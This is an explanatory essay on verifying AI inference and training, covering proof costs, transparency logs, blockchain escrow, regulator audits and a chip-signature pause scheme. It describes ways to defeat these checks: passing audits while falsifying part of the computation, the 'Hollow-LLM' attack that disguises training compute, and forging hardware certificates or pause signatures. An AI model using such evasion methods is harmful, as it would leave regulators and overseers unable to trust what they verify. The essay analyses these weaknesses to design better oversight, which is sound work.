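The cost of compression for a model of Maverick's size is missing. If compression took ten minutes on one GPU, it would add 42 cents and become the largest part of the total cost.

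### Sharing the gas

Several answers can share one compressed proof. Suppose the contract needs 10,000 gas to match each answer to its request and record it, and all the answers share the other 240,000 gas.

| Answers sharing a proof | Gas per answer | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 6.7 cents |
| 10 | 34,000 | 0.9 cents |
| 100 | 12,400 | 0.33 cents |
| 1,000 | 10,240 | 0.27 cents |

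Most of the saving comes from batching the first hundred answers, but a lender who scores one applicant a minute would need about 100 minutes to fill that batch. Merging the proofs also takes GPU time that the table leaves out.

Checking proofs on secondary networks such as Base and Arbitrum, which settle on Ethereum in bulk, can also save money. The x402 payments on Base cost about a quarter of a cent each in gas, so a proof check that used three times as much gas would cost less than a cent. But users then depend on whoever orders the network's transactions and whoever can replace its code, which may mean trusting a company again.

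### How much must be at stake

A check is worth paying for if it prevents more loss, on average, than it costs. Let $f$ be the probability that an unchecked operator would falsify the answer, $V$ the loss if that happened, and $c$ the extra cost of the check compared with taking the operator's word. If the check reliably stops the fraud, it pays for itself when

$$fV>c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad V>\frac{c}{f}.$$

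For a hardware certificate, $c$ is about 0.19 cents. For a proof, it is about 6.5 cents before compression.

Re-running costs more as the stakes rise, because the payment $V$ has to wait out the challenge window and the operator has to lock up a deposit. If checkers catch a cheat with probability $p$, the smallest deposit that deters cheating is $V(1-p)/p$. Together, the two sums come to

$$V+\frac{1-p}{p}V=\frac{V}{p}.$$

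At 5% interest, locking up $V/p$ for a week costs about $0.00096\,V/p$. For the $10,000 payment, with checkers who catch 99% of cheats, that is $9.69, or about 145 times the gas for checking a proof. Someone could advance the farmer the money, but would have to charge for the same week's interest.

The next table shows the smallest loss at which each check pays for itself.

| Check | Operator would cheat 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
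|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware certificate | $0.19 | $1.90 | $190 |
| Compressed proof, before compression costs | $6.50 | $65 | $6,500 |
| Re-running, one-week window, 99% caught | $5.80 | $1,700 | never |

Ten minutes of GPU time for compression would raise the proof's middle figure from $65 to about $480. Re-running is never worthwhile in the last column because the interest costs more than the fraud that re-running prevents. A one-hour window would cut that interest by a factor of 168 but leave honest challengers little time to respond.

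Hardware is a weaker option than its row makes it look, because equipment costing less than $1,000 can forge the certificates. An operator who owns the machine and could steal $10,000 has a good reason to buy that equipment. The row is accurate only if the machine is in a data centre the farmer has reason to trust, or if no operator in the network can steal more than the attack costs.

The proof row assumes a small proof on the elliptic curve BN254, which the Ethereum Foundation now considers insecure. Contracts can check hash-based proofs instead, but these use millions of gas. At five million gas, one check would cost $1.33, and the middle figure would rise to about $1,300. Sharing the check among 100 answers would bring the cost down to 1.6 cents each, so replacing BN254 would raise the cost per answer much more for occasional users than for busy services.

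For the farmer and the insurer, the AI's mistakes may be a larger risk than fraud. In Chainlink's test, GPT-4o settled 10.7% of prediction markets wrongly. At that error rate, mistakes on a $10,000 decision would cost $1,070 on average, while an operator who cheats once in 1,000 times would cost $10 on average. The farmer and the insurer would therefore benefit more from spending on a better judge or a human appeal than on a better proof.

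### Checking without a blockchain

FlashProve doesn't use a blockchain, since users check its proofs on their own computers. Similarly, noze says a company can use a hardware certificate now if it only has to show an auditor that a model ran in a controlled environment, and if it accepts that the certificate doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks.

A signed receipt, like those EigenAI's operators publish, is simpler still. As Song objects, it is only a statement by the party under suspicion, but the signature makes a lie easier to punish. If an auditor later finds that the model could not have produced the reply, the provider cannot deny having made the claim.

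The provider could still backdate its receipts or publish different model commitments to different customers. A transparency log makes both hard. It is a public record that keeps its entries in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes the tree's signed top hash.

The web already depends on logs of this kind. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for Google's sites. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that has no coin and charges no gas fees. Chrome now rejects new website certificates that aren't in the logs.

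A log's operator can still show one version of the log to one customer and another version to the rest. Independent witnesses therefore have to compare the signed hashes. A blockchain does this comparison for its users, because its validators must agree on a single history. More importantly, it can also hold money and pay it out without anyone's approval.

Courts can enforce payment under a contract too, if the parties know each other's names and the court has power over both. They can also reverse mistakes, which answers Schneier's complaint that blockchain users have nobody to appeal to. But a customer will not sue over a cent's worth of tokens, so the threat of a lawsuit mainly protects large customers, or small ones when a regulator acts for many of them.

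### A person using a hosted model

The developer who asks a reseller's model about a security flaw gains almost nothing from a blockchain, because no payment depends on the result and the developer can check the original proof at home. Checking a compressed proof on Ethereum would cost 6.7 cents, more than 700 times the cost of generating the answer.

Proving every reply would still be expensive for the provider. Under Song's proposal, the provider runs its model normally, commits to a record of the computation for each reply, and later proves only about 1% of the replies. In a test on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, proving took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as the ordinary run of 5.54 seconds. Proving 1% of replies would therefore roughly double the provider's computing bill. The user could choose which replies to audit after receiving the commitments, so the random choice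 doesn't require a blockchain.

Even the audited replies get only a partial check. The verifier tests random pieces of the computation and accepts small rounding differences. If half the computation is wrong, each test has an even chance of landing on a correct piece, so 105 tests all miss the fraud with probability $2^{-105}$. This leaves a wide margin even for a provider that makes $2^{64}$ attempts, since

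$$2^{64}\times2^{-105}=2^{-41}.$$

A provider that falsifies just under half of the computation can pass under the default settings. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 691 tests instead of 105 in each of three groups and make the proof cost 6.6 times as much. Song argues that real cheating, such as switching to a smaller model, usually affects nearly all of the computation. In a test on the small Qwen model, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 attacks, which included 4-bit weights, skipped layers and a changed hidden prompt.

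This design also avoids a privacy problem in systems that prove a whole-number copy of the model. In those systems, hidden intermediate values determine whether an honest provider can prove a reply, so the pattern of failures over many requests can leak information about those values.

A refund clause in the terms of service can penalize cheating without a deposit on a blockchain. A provider that runs a cheaper model saves at most the cost of the answer. If audits catch 1% of these substitutions, a promise to refund the last hundred answers after each failed audit is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

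If the weights are public, the provider doesn't need to hide them and can use a simpler proof. *Sable* (2026) describes one for auditors of open-weight models. Its proofs are 6 to 27 times as large as FlashProve's, or roughly 110 to 510 MB. They are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model.

None of this shows that the vendor committed to a good model. Constantin points out that independent evaluators, who already test labs' models, could use proofs to confirm that the public gets the model they tested. A customer would then need the evaluator's report, the commitment it names, and occasional proofs that match the commitment. An evaluator could publish all of this on its website or in a transparency log.

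### Two strangers with money in a contract

Ana and the lenders, by contrast, already have their money on the blockchain, and the contract will release it as soon as the evidence is valid. They may also live in countries whose courts won't enforce each other's judgments. An escrow company could check the proof and make the payment instead. At an assumed fee of 1%, it would charge $100 on a $10,000 loan, and both sides would have to trust it not to keep the money.

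But the blockchain is also why Ana must deposit $12,000 to borrow $10,000. The contract cannot sue her, so it has to hold collateral worth more than the loan. A bank that knows her name and salary could lend her $10,000 with no collateral. For a borrower with an ordinary bank account and credit record, the bank is probably the better choice, and a verified AI score does not change that.

The score is still worth something to a borrower who uses the contract. A score of 30 or less lowers Ana's deposit from $15,000 to $12,000. At 5% interest, the use of that $3,000 for a year is worth $150, so she would come out ahead even if the proof cost a dollar or two.

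The lenders lose less from a false score than the size of the loan suggests, because they still hold the collateral. They lose money only if its value falls below the debt before the contract can sell it. Ether fell 15.9% in 24 hours on 5 December. That would have cut $12,000 of ether collateral to $10,092, just above a $10,000 debt, and $15,000 to $12,615. A 30% fall would have left the lenders with $8,400 against the same debt, a loss of $1,600 that the larger deposit would have prevented.

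The drought contract has more at stake on each answer, because a false report of a failed crop costs the insurer the whole $10,000. But the insurer is a licensed company and the farmer is an identifiable person with a known field, so either can be taken to court. An ordinary insurance policy plus a transparency log of the model's answers would probably serve them better than a smart contract. A smart contract makes more sense if the insurer is a pool of anonymous investors abroad, or if farmers have good reason to doubt that the courts would make an insurer pay.

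A public blockchain is therefore worth its gas fees when the parties have no authority they both trust, a program can check the condition for payment, and the money is already in a form the contract can hold. If both parties trust a court or a bank, using it is usually cheaper. If a program can't check the condition, the parties must rely on a judge, and they could let the judge hold the money.

### A regulator checking a developer

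Regulators mainly want to know about training. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than about $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A US executive order used a threshold of $10^{26}$ until its revocation in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that in both cases the regulator relied on the developer to report the figure.

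Proofs of individual answers can help a little. Anthropic suggests they could become part of a toolkit for checking that companies follow rules on the pace of AI development, for instance by accounting for chips that a company says it uses to answer users.

Song describes an attack, Hollow-LLM, that weakens this idea. When a proof system makes the architecture public and hides the weights, a company can commit to a nominally huge model whose weights are mostly zero or follow a simple pattern. The proofs would be valid, but running the model would take very little computation. The company could claim that its chips were fully occupied while it used most of them for training. The regulator would have to test whether the committed model is as capable as its size suggests.

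*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor run such a test without seeing the weights. The auditor chooses a measure and a range of acceptable scores. The developer then commits to the finished model, and the auditor reveals the test texts only afterwards, as in the lenders' test on past loans. The developer runs the model on these texts and returns its score with a zero-knowledge proof.

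The usual measure is the loss, which shows how well a model predicts the next token:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i\log p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i).$$

If a model assigned probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 to the correct tokens in a two-token test, its loss would be $0.69+1.39=2.08$. A perfect prediction would give 0. The auditor could also compare the loss on texts about two groups of people to look for bias, or measure it on one private document, since an unusually low loss suggests that the model memorized the document. To check safety, the auditor could score how readily the model refuses dangerous requests.

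Generating the proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times cover the main operations on 512-token texts, not a complete proof.

Liang and colleagues' method shows what the finished model can do, but not how much computation or what data went into it, even though the paper's title describes a proof of training. They chose this limit because proving the training itself is so slow. They cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes for each training step of the image network VGG-11, so 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

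### Proving a training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that a regulator could check a large training run by proving only a random sample of it. Their blueprint, from June 2026, works like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the training plan, the data and the initial weights on a public ledger.
2. During training, the GPUs hash some of the intermediate results at every step, and the developer adds the hashes to the ledger.
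3. Devices that the auditor installs on the network record the traffic between the machines.
4. The auditor signs the last hash, which freezes the record, and then reveals which steps it will check.
5. The developer re-runs those steps and proves that the committed plan produces both the published hashes and the recorded traffic.

The network devices give the auditor something physical to compare with the record. Without them, a developer would control all the evidence and could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The same proofs could show at each stage that the total computation was still below a legal limit.

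For a $100 million run of a model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add $2 million to $10 million, mostly to make the GPUs' computations repeatable. The estimate excludes the cost of the proofs. Storing the weights for the last 100 steps would take 81 TB, which is modest for a cluster large enough for such a run. The team expects a working proof of concept in about three years, and special verification chips in six to ten.

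Those figures are estimates, not measurements, and the plan covers only dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many leading models are mixtures of experts. The plan also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which is used in much of their later training. It doesn't cover runs spread over several data centres either, and it can't reveal a run that the developer never declared, in a building the auditor doesn't know about. To find such a run, an inspector has to count chips or measure electricity use.

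The public ledger need not be a blockchain. Posting one hash a day to Ethereum would be affordable, at about half a cent per hash or 60 cents for a 100-day run, but a national regulator can store the hashes itself and fine a developer who breaks the rules. Parties to a treaty could each keep a copy and compare them. A public blockchain would add something only if outsiders also wanted to check the record, or if a government feared that the others might alter their copies together.

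Past treaties have relied on inspections rather than shared ledgers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite inspections of nuclear material and chemical plants, and contrast them with the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no verification system.

### Chips that need a weekly signature

In his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin described a scheme for controlling AI chips directly. Each industrial AI chip would contain a small trusted component that lets it keep running only if it receives signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. If any of them withheld its signature, industrial AI hardware everywhere would stop within a week. Consumer hardware would be exempt.

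Buterin presented this as a fallback in case legal liability for AI companies and users proved too weak. It was meant to cut the world's available AI computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give society time to prepare for a dangerous development.

The signatures would not name any particular chip, so the three bodies could not let one country's data centres run while stopping another's. Buterin added that the chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. This would be a good use of a blockchain, because without the proof the three bodies could secretly send signatures to a favoured government while the rest of the world believed that the pause was in force.

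By Buterin's grading of trust, one honest body out of three is enough to stop the chips, while all three must cooperate to keep them running. This protects well against a reckless race, but in a dispute any one of the three could threaten to shut down the world's AI industry to get its way. Requiring only two signatures out of three would make that harder, but it would also let two reckless bodies keep the chips running.

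The trusted component is also the kind of hardware that researchers defeated in 2025 with cheap equipment. Here the attacker might be a government that owns the data centre and has years to study the chip, so inspectors would still have to visit. The component would also need post-quantum signatures from the start. If it used an elliptic curve that somebody later broke, attackers could forge signatures to switch the chips back on, and replacing the component in millions of chips would take years.

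### Checks beyond one company

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, published on 28 November 2026, Buterin (2026) returns to the question of who should control advanced AI and disagrees with the writer Scott Alexander. The essay discusses "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", a proposal that employees should resign and tell the public if they believe their AI company is building something catastrophic. Alexander opposes this proposal and prefers "Plan C", in which the more careful companies race ahead, use their lead to work on safety, and release their systems at the last possible moment before less careful rivals catch up.

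Buterin thinks that Plan C is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race, because supporters of both conclude that the good people must build powerful AI first. As EconoTimes reported on 5 December, he objects that the plan depends on the systems being controllable, the company keeping its promises under competition, and rivals cooperating with whoever pulls ahead, all of which are uncertain. If several laboratories follow the plan, each will see the others as the danger.

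Buterin's alternative combines public access to models, widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also wants model weights split up instead of held in one place. He says he has only medium confidence in the whole argument.

Cryptographic checks fit this programme because a rival laboratory or a foreign government can verify a proof without trusting the company that made it. But proofs can't set or enforce limits on what a company builds. Governments could, but they would have to agree on the rules first.

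Anyone can re-run a model whose weights are public and confirm its answers, so users no longer depend on a single provider's word. But nobody can recall the weights once they are public. Withholding a weekly signature could still stop the data centres that run an open model, but not copies on consumer machines, which the 2025 scheme does not cover.
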